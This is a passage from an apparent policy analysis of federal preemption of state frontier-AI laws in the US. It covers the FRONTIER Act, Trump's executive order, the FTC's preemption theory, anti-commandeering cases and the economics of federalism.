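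The simplest solution would be to drop the comparison and let states add any duty that a developer could obey along with the federal ones. Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, proposed something close to this at the December debate. The drawback for developers is that weaker state duties would also remain in force. A company that had reported an incident to the federal government within 72 hours might have to file another report with California.

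Companies would gain much less from a floor than from a ceiling, because a floor would let each state set stricter rules and so would not guarantee the single national rule that some companies want. The trade group CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. That figure is poor evidence about frontier rules, because it rests on the CCIA chief economist's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers displacing state AI laws in general, most of which section 9 would leave alone.

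Democrats come close to insisting that federal standards be a floor that states can exceed. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is willing to override weaker state rules but has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would set a floor.

### What states would get in return

Under the FRONTIER Act, every state would benefit from federal duties that are stronger than current state law in several respects. The duties would grow with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

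| Type of developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, have a yearly compliance audit and register |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also have a licensed outside body assess its safeguards at least every six months |

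The state laws leave the contents of a framework largely to the developer. Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. The largest developers' assessors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which goes well beyond the compliance audit in Illinois.

However, the bill sets no direct penalty for a model that fails this test. The developer must tell the assessor how it plans to address any problem, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary's regulations could require more. The test is also hard to apply. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, so an optimistic assessor could approve almost anything.

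The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models. The biology start-up example shows why states could not fill this gap by requiring incident reports.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. This would help most states, which can't count on seeing the reports that developers file in California. The Ohio attorney general, for example, could receive reports through the Commerce Department even if Ohio had no frontier AI law.

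Those who opted in could also sue developers that broke the transparency and assessment rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The federal government would keep control of these cases. A state attorney general normally has to notify the U.S. Attorney General before suing. The state can't sue if the federal government has already sued over the same violation, and if the federal government sues later, the court must suspend the state's case. A state could continue only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore bring a weak case and settle it for little money, which might prevent the state from ever arguing its own.

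A smaller problem is that the bill lets attorneys general opt in under the Under Secretary's regulations, but says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. The rules on frameworks and assessors, by contrast, have a 180-day deadline. An Under Secretary who didn't want state involvement could delay the opt-in regulations and argue that no state can opt in without them. Congress could fix this by adding a deadline.

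In Feeley and Rubin's terms, the states' enforcement role is decentralization rather than federalism, because Congress could take it away. State attorneys general could punish a developer for ignoring its framework, but a state couldn't strengthen the federal requirements if they turned out to be too weak. A state with a good attorney general and no frontier law would benefit overall. California would give up more, since it has already used the power that section 9 takes away.

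### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a frontier model, including the developer's own internal use of it, if that work presented an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws contains this power. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending.

An order would work in stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
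2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order before then.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

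If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order unless the facts were materially different. These limits protect developers from indefinite suspensions, but could be a problem if the government needed months to understand an unfamiliar model.

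Developers could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the federal appeals court there. No court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models that the developer trained largely on its outputs.

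The bill makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from a president who wanted to use a supposed emergency to punish a company he disliked. He would have to act through the Secretary, follow the procedure and defend the order in court. But the president can fire the Secretary, so the protection would come mostly from the procedure and the courts.

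The same clause would make the Secretary a single point of failure. The bill allows but does not require the Secretary to act, even when a licensed assessor reports that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary ignored the warning, the Homeland Security Department could not step in on the basis of that risk. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order slowdowns and shutdowns of powerful AI systems. But if Congress passed both bills as written, the department might be unable to use this power against the most urgent dangers, because the FRONTIER Act recognizes other authority only if the law granting it expressly refers to the emergency-order section.

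A rival bill could have the same problem. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency held up a release because it feared an imminent catastrophe, the developer could cite the exclusivity clause. Congress could prevent both problems by referring to the emergency-order section in the other bills.

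The exclusivity clause does not apply to states, and section 9 does not mention state emergency powers. A governor or state court might therefore be able to restrict a dangerous model when the Commerce Secretary refused to. The developer would argue that this obstructed the federal scheme. That argument would be strong if the Secretary had examined the model and decided against an order, but weaker if the Secretary had never examined it. The bill would have been clearer if it had specified whether states have this power.

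## What the federal executive can do without a statute, and what states may refuse

President Trump has tried to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, after preemption had failed in the Senate and again in the annual defense bill, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress adopted one.

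### What Trump told the agencies to do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. This one gave several of them jobs and deadlines:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous state laws and say which ones the task force should look at.
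- Commerce also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could still qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
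- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, had to explain when its own statute preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a preemption bill that would exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so the task force can still challenge state laws on these subjects.

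Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, which is about discrimination, not catastrophic risk. But lawyers thought the Commerce list might include others, and Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws at risk.

### Why an order is not enough

The order preempts nothing by itself, as Mondaq points out. It is neither a statute nor a treaty, so the Supremacy Clause does not put it above state law. The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States had violated the rights of Mexican citizens on death row, and President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the president could not displace Texas law on his own.

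A president has more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with other countries. The administration could argue that state frontier laws interfere with its diplomacy on AI. But in *Medellín* the Court read that line of cases narrowly, as being about settling claims between countries, and publishing a safety framework in California does not obviously interfere with diplomacy.

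Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the statutes on airline fares and car emissions, in which Congress itself overrode the states. Without such a statute, the administration has to persuade a court that a state AI law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, and it has several theories for arguing this.

One argument against state AI laws is that they burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law made that harder to argue. Free speech challenges are a bigger threat to the frontier AI laws, because most of their requirements are about disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework on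 catastrophic risk likewise forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. California would answer that a framework describes how a company keeps its product safe, and courts are usually more willing to let governments require factual information about products.

The administration might regret a win for the developer, however, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. A ruling that California can't require developers to publish frameworks would also endanger the framework requirement in the FRONTIER Act.

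The theory that the FCC can preempt state AI laws is weak, because Congress gave the commission power over communication by wire and radio and has never told it to regulate AI models. The commission once repealed federal rules that barred internet providers from favoring some traffic, and tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules, because the commission can't preempt states in an area where it has no power to regulate.

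### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement, nearly four months after Trump's deadline. According to the FTC (2026), a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The argument, which Arnold & Porter (2026) also describes, goes roughly like this:

1. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices.
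2. Users expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly distorts the answers to serve some other aim.
3. Some state laws require companies to distort answers in this way.
4. A company can't obey both such a state law and the FTC Act, so the state law is preempted.

The third step assumes a lot about Colorado's law, which required reasonable care to prevent discrimination but did not require anyone to give false answers. The fourth step fails if a company can disclose its adjustment to users, because the adjustment is then no longer secret and the company can obey both laws.

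The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected in its comments that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, also disputed the FTC's authority in a joint comment with other groups. It argued that the FTC would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, which would violate the First Amendment. Miller and Whitford (2026) report that even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the FTC's statement would work.

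Finalizing the statement would not fix these problems. The Food and Drug Administration announced in 2006 that its approval of a drug label preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that announcement no weight and let an injured patient keep her award. A court would probably treat an FTC policy statement the same way. The statement would describe what the FTC might sue over, and the court would decide for itself what the FTC Act preempts.

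The theory hardly applies to frontier laws. SB 53 and the laws modeled on it require developers to publish and report information, but do not regulate the model's answers. A stricter state law might require a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. The model would then withhold true information, but an open refusal does not mislead the user.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that covered systems used in important decisions, such as hiring. xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, making six constitutional claims, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the act was due to take effect on June 30.

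The department made two claims, both under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It argued that the act pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, and that the act unfairly exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not claim preemption. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint did not mention effects on other states either, even though Trump had listed interstate commerce among the grounds for such suits.

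The choice had a practical advantage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge let the department join the case on the day it asked, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join certain equal protection cases. That right covers discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, so the department could not use it against SB 53, which concerns neither.

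On April 27 the court approved an agreement in which Colorado's attorney general promised not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to make that request until the state had finished writing its regulations. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law. According to the National Law Review, it replaced the general duties of care for developers and users of AI systems with narrower obligations on automated decision-making. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". As of mid-November the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of the claims.

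Colorado did not lose in court, but it may have given in to pressure. The timing suggests it did, since legislators introduced the replacement a few days after the court approved the pause. But Polis already had reservations about the act when he signed it in 2024. In May 2025 he, the attorney general and several other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, as xAI (2026) noted in its complaint. The legislature postponed the act by five months, well before Trump signed the order. Colorado would probably have weakened the law anyway, and the lawsuit may have made it do so sooner.

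The FTC proposal still used Colorado's old AI law as its main example seven weeks after the state rewrote it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the old law.

### Other cases, and a letter to Utah

xAI has had more success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The company sued in late July, arguing only that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department filed a statement on its side in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that she or he did not discuss whether the speech claim was likely to succeed. In October a federal appeals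 court paused the law while it considers xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order with no reasons (CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* has the details).

That pause is a legal setback for a state, but it has no bearing on preemption. Since Trump signed the order, no court appears to have ruled on whether existing federal law preempts a state AI law. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC would get such a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

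In Utah, the administration opposed a state AI bill without going to court. Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, resembled SB 53. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and those with popular chatbots that minors might use to have a child protection plan as well. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate.

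The letter had no legal force. It may have worked because Republicans run the Utah legislature and did not want a fight with a Republican president, though many bills die in state senates without such a letter. The letter does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically. Broadband Breakfast reports that in June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have had other reasons for choosing him.

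| Tool | Can it displace a state law by itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department lawsuits | No, a court must agree | Colorado agreed to a pause and rewrote its law before any ruling |
| Broadband money | No, a state can keep its law and lose the money | Depends on the Commerce list, which was overdue in April |
| FTC statement | No | Still a proposal in late November |
| White House letter | No | HB 286 died in the Utah Senate |

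Elsewhere, the pressure did not stop New York, Connecticut and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, from enacting rules for frontier developers after Trump signed the order. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The task force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi created on January 9, is no longer a separate body. Her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in October, and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body inherited its staff and open matters. The new body's job is much wider and includes prosecuting foreign agents and fraudsters who misuse AI. It can still sue states, but that is no longer anyone's sole responsibility.

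### The rule against commandeering

The president can't order states to drop their AI laws, and even Congress can't order them to help carry out a federal one. The Supreme Court developed this anti-commandeering rule in three main cases.

*New York v. United States* (1992) concerned a federal law meant to make each state arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste produced within its borders. A state that failed to do so by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste and compensate the producers for any harm. The Court struck down that penalty because it forced states either to regulate as Congress wished or to take on the producers' liabilities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor worried mainly that voters would blame state officials for unpopular rules that Congress had made them pass. But the Court upheld two milder incentives, involving money and access to other states' disposal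 sites, and said Congress may let states choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal law preempt theirs.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officials. Congress had told local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal computer system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, refused, and the Court sided with them 5 to 4. The federal system started the following year, and gun dealers used it instead.

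New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the federal government argued that telling a state not to pass a law is different from telling it to pass one. The Court saw no real difference, since Congress gives orders to a state legislature in both cases. Justice Samuel Alito explained that a preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's powers and must regulate private parties, not states.

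### Is a moratorium an order to the states?

A moratorium might fail Alito's second condition. Suppose Congress barred states from enforcing AI safety laws for five years and adopted no safety rules of its own. Critics could say that this is just like the gambling law, because Congress would be telling states what not to do while leaving the industry unregulated.

Congress probably has the better argument. Alito said that wording is not decisive. The airline act also tells states what they may not do, but it is valid because it gives airlines a right. The gambling law made states keep their own bans and gave nobody a right to take bets. A moratorium would be more like the airline act, since a developer sued under SB 53 could cite the moratorium to have the case dismissed.

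Since 1998, Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access, with a few exceptions for older taxes, without imposing a federal tax instead. But airlines still had federal safety regulators after 1978, and the Court has never squarely decided whether Congress can free an industry from state safety rules without replacing them.

Small changes in what Congress forbids would matter a great deal:

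| What Congress enacts | Likely result under *Murphy* |
|---|---|
| States must inspect AI laboratories | Invalid, because it orders states to regulate |
| States may not permit the release of untested models | Invalid, like the gambling law |
| Developers may not release untested models | Valid, because it regulates developers |
| Developers may offer models free of state safety rules | Probably valid, like the airline act |
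| States may not limit their own agencies' use of AI | Probably invalid, because it tells states how to run themselves |

A broadly worded moratorium could fall under both of the last two rows. A court might then uphold it for state laws on private developers but strike it down for others, such as a state law that bars the police from using an AI system.

### Money with conditions

Congress can often use conditions on federal funding to get states to do what it can't order them to do. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a federal law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the condition, and the Court upheld it by 7 to 2. The Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare, and that the conditions must be clear, relate to the program's purpose and not require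 anything unconstitutional. It added that a financial inducement could in theory be large enough to amount to compulsion.

The Court first found a funding condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could have lost all its existing Medicaid money. For the average state that was more than 10% of its budget, compared with less than half of 1% for South Dakota in *Dole*. Seven justices thought this left states no real choice. Under the ruling, the federal government could withhold only the expansion money from states that refused.

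Trump's broadband condition is not coercive by this measure. About $21 billion is at stake for all the states, according to Mondaq, and together they spend roughly $3 trillion a year. But the condition has other weaknesses. Congress created the program in 2021 to get people online and attached no condition about AI laws, so states had no notice of one when they joined. Trump tried to connect the condition to the program by having Commerce explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, but it is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety framework would prevent those projects from being built.

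The biggest problem is that the power to attach conditions to federal funds belongs to Congress, and an agency can add only those Congress has allowed. A new statute could solve this, and the Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium would have used broadband money this way. Until then, a state that lost funds would have a good case, but its projects would go unfunded while it waited for a court to rule, so even a legally weak threat could make a poor state hesitate.

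The condition also depends on the Commerce list, which was due on March 11. Jenner & Block's account of the Colorado case suggests that Commerce had still not published it when the Justice Department joined the suit. Without the list, no state has a "listed" law, and the FCC's deadline to begin its work does not start to run.

### Why refusing to help matters little for frontier AI

A state's right to refuse is valuable when the federal government needs many people to enforce a law. State and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests, so when states legalized the drug and their police stopped making those arrests, there were too few federal agents to take over. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, but the ban had little effect on most users in those states.

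By contrast, the federal government could regulate frontier AI with little or no help from the states. The House draft of June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of four companies. A federal agency that assigned 50 inspectors to each company would need 200 people, none of whom would have to come from California's government. The agency could also demand documents, fine a company or go to federal court without a governor's help. If every state attorney general declined to help enforce the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could still enforce it.

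When states have refused to help in the past, Congress has sometimes given the work to federal officials. In *Prigg* (1842), the Supreme Court accepted that states could bar their officials from helping to return people who had escaped slavery. Several northern states then did so, and in 1850 Congress assigned the work to federal commissioners. Replacing state AI inspectors with federal ones would be far easier, because they would have only a few companies to inspect.

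A state's power to refuse also has limits. State judges must apply valid federal law. California could refuse to let its own officials help federal inspectors, but it could not forbid OpenAI's staff from answering the inspectors' questions.

State cooperation would matter more outside the laboratories. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, local hospitals and state health departments would probably see the first victims. States now send most of their disease reports to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention voluntarily. In *Printz*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress could require states to provide such information, so a federal agency that wanted early warning of an AI-assisted attack would be wise to maintain good relations with the states. It would also need state and local emergency services after an attack on a power grid or water system.

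States also hold information about the companies, such as the confidential incident reports that developers file in California. A federal agency that lacks the power to require such reports would have to ask the states for this information.

Data centers give states more bargaining power. State and local governments decide much of what companies may build, and state commissions regulate the local electricity supply. When he signed the order, Trump complained that AI companies could "forget it" if they needed fifty different approvals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). A state that opposed federal AI policy could delay approving new sites. But developers can build elsewhere, and a state that turned them away would lose jobs and tax revenue without making any model safer.

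States would have more power to obstruct federal AI rules if dangerous models became cheap to train. Two hundred federal inspectors can watch four companies, but not ten thousand people with rented computers. A federal agency would then depend on local police to investigate and seize equipment, as federal drug enforcement does, and a state could seriously weaken enforcement of a federal safety rule by telling its police not to help.

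## Which level regulates dangerous technology better

The federal government could inspect a few frontier developers without any help from the states, but it wouldn't necessarily do the job better than they would. To compare the two levels, it helps to ask:

- Who suffers if a model causes a catastrophe?
- Who has the expertise and the secret information to tell whether a model is dangerous?
- Who can act quickly?
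- How much does it cost companies to obey two sets of rules?
- What happens when a regulator makes a mistake?

### Matching the regulator to the harm

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates gave the standard economic argument for local control, which he called the decentralization theorem. It concerns public goods, such as parks and street lighting, whose benefits stay in one place. The theorem has three conditions:

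1. What one state provides does not help or harm people in other states.
2. The national government can't provide it more cheaply than the states can.
3. The national government would provide the same level everywhere.

If all three hold, people are at least as well off when each state sets the rule that suits its own residents as they are under a single national rule, and better off when residents of different states want different things. Suppose that, on a strictness scale, people in Utah want a chatbot rule at 70 and people in Nevada want one at 30. A national rule at 50 is 20 points from what either state wants, while separate rules can match both.

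Some economists object to the third condition because nothing forces a national government to treat every place alike. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) defended the condition, arguing that a national agency rarely knows what people in each place want, and that even if it did, politicians would face pressure to treat everyone equally. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, assigning each function to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs.

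Frontier AI clearly fails the first condition, because an engineered virus released in Ohio would spread to other states. It probably fails the second too, since a model that is safe in one state is mostly safe in the others, and having fifty agencies check it would waste effort. The local knowledge that Oates valued is of little use. Utah's legislators know their schools and hospitals better than Congress does, but they have no special knowledge of whether a model can help design a pathogen. By Oates's rule of thumb, even the United States is too small a jurisdiction, because a pandemic would also cross national borders.

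A state that counts only its own gains and losses can reject a rule that would benefit the country or adopt one that would harm it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 million and prevent $150 million of expected harm, spread evenly over the population. The country should adopt it. California has about 12% of the population, so it would gain $18 million. But if half the cost fell on its companies and their workers, it would lose $50 million and reject the rule. Illinois, with about 4% of the population, would gain $6 million. If it bore only 2% of the cost, it would lose $2 million and adopt the rule. It would still adopt the rule if the total cost were $250 million, even though the country would be $100 million worse off.

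California regulated first anyway, perhaps because SB 53 costs its companies little, or because its legislators care about people elsewhere. State control can still be better when harm crosses borders. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that if states choose to spend more on a public good than the national government would, people can gain more from decentralization as the benefits spread further across borders. Frontier AI roughly fits this case while Congress does nothing, because Texans benefit when California makes a developer more careful.

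There is also less evidence for a race to the bottom than many people expect. Oates describes a handful of studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states. None found that states let pollution get worse or that spending on reducing it fell. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because voters notice when the air in their state gets dirtier, but they might not notice that their state had let an AI developer take more risks until there was an accident.

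### States as laboratories

Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known argument for letting states experiment. Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and could refuse one if existing companies already met demand. Ernest Liebmann built an ice plant in Oklahoma City without a license, and a licensed competitor sued to stop him. The Court sided with Liebmann in March 1932, but Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state should be free to try new economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in Center for the Study of Federalism, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*).

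Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not endanger the rest of the country was easy to meet with ice. If Oklahoma's license system failed, Oklahomans would pay too much for ice and Texans would barely be affected. With frontier AI, the risk to other states depends on whether the state is loosening or tightening the rules. If Texas attracted a laboratory by promising never to inspect it, and the experiment failed, people in every state could die. If the Illinois audit requirement fails, developers will have wasted money on auditors and some users may wait longer for a model. Brandeis's argument therefore supports state rules above a federal floor much better than it supports exemptions from one.

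It is also hard to learn from experiments meant to prevent rare events. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a good state law halves it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90% without the law and about 95% with it. After a decade without a catastrophe, legislators would have learned almost nothing about whether the law worked. They would also have no comparison group, since developers usually offer the same model in states with and without the law.

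States can still learn more ordinary things about how their laws work. By 2030, Illinois should know what an audit costs and whether auditors find anything the developer had missed. New York may find out whether reports filed within 72 hours contain enough facts to be useful. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said at the December debate that states could test different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on, according to Keith. That is a good reason to have a few different state laws, but a much weaker reason to have fifty.

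### The $600 billion estimate

Supporters of preemption say that this kind of variety is expensive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) provides the largest number they cite, estimating that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, so its members would benefit from the policy.

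Most of the total is extra tax revenue ($561 billion). CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, started with a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). He multiplied each year's extra GDP by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects, and added up the results.

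The Penn Wharton figure is an estimate of everything AI will add to the economy. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which makes sense only if AI would add nothing while state laws remained in force. If preemption increased AI's contribution by a tenth, the same method would give $56 billion over the decade, and an increase of a hundredth would give under $6 billion.

The remaining $39 billion comes from savings on federal contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption would increase its use by 20%, so contractors would become 3% more productive and pass the savings on. He gives no evidence for the 20%. His estimate from six months earlier, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), used the same 20% but came to less than half the total.

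| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The estimated cost of state laws doubled over the summer because Wagener switched to a forecast in which AI's contribution to GDP grows every year.

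Independent researchers have estimated AI's effect on the federal budget, but apparently not the effect of preemption. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) uses the same Penn Wharton forecast with the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb and finds that AI could reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. Debt also depends on spending and interest, so this figure isn't directly comparable with CCIA's. Still, it is odd that the estimated benefit from all of AI is smaller than the benefit CCIA expects from preemption alone. Other forecasts are much higher or lower. A Yale model described in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) shows little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI brings slow growth, and $216 billion more if it brings rapid growth. CCIA's figure for 2030 is $47 billion. Nobody can say how much of these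 effects depends on state law.

Other estimates do concern particular state laws, but not laws on frontier AI. Jordan Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its AI Act, but the state has since replaced that act with a narrower one. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* quotes an assessment of California's rules on privacy, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The estimated first-year costs total about $3.4 billion, mainly because the rules apply to so many ordinary businesses.

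Frontier laws place their heavier duties on very few companies. If twelve developers each spent $10 million a year (an invented and probably high figure) complying with state frontier laws, the cost over ten years would be $1.2 billion, or 0.2% of CCIA's estimate. Delaying a valuable model by several months could cost far more, but SB 53 and the laws based on it do not require developers to wait for approval.

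### How many state AI laws are there?

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its source was last updated on July 10 of that year, before California enacted SB 53 or New York enacted the RAISE Act, so the count of 131 excludes both laws.

MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of 136 laws placed a mandate on private companies that develop or use AI. Of those 26, 16 were about companies using AI, in areas such as healthcare, pricing and food delivery. Many of the other 110 governed the state's own use of AI, banned certain deepfakes or paid for things like AI education. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) found that 33 of the 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or users, and that 12 states had passed them.

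Frontier laws are a small part of that minority. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), frontier and foundation models account for 2.9% of bills, and AI safety accounts for another 5.4%. Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, 2026, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, and named Illinois as the only state then about to join California and New York with a full frontier law.

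Companies' complaint about differing state laws has some basis. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year, and warns that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. This burden may justify federal rules on chatbots or hiring software, but SB 53's main duties don't apply to start-ups with little revenue.

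### Nuclear power: federal safety, state economics

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state rules on new technologies for one of three reasons: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one unusual state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise. Nuclear power is a clear example of the third.

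The federal government has controlled radiation safety since the start of the nuclear power industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor and stations inspectors at the plants. It had around 2,800 staff in 2024 for 94 operating reactors. States decide whether they need the electricity, what customers pay for it and where a plant can go. Because of that division, the Supreme Court upheld California's 1976 halt on new plants in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983). The halt has lasted for decades because the federal government still has no permanent repository for the waste.

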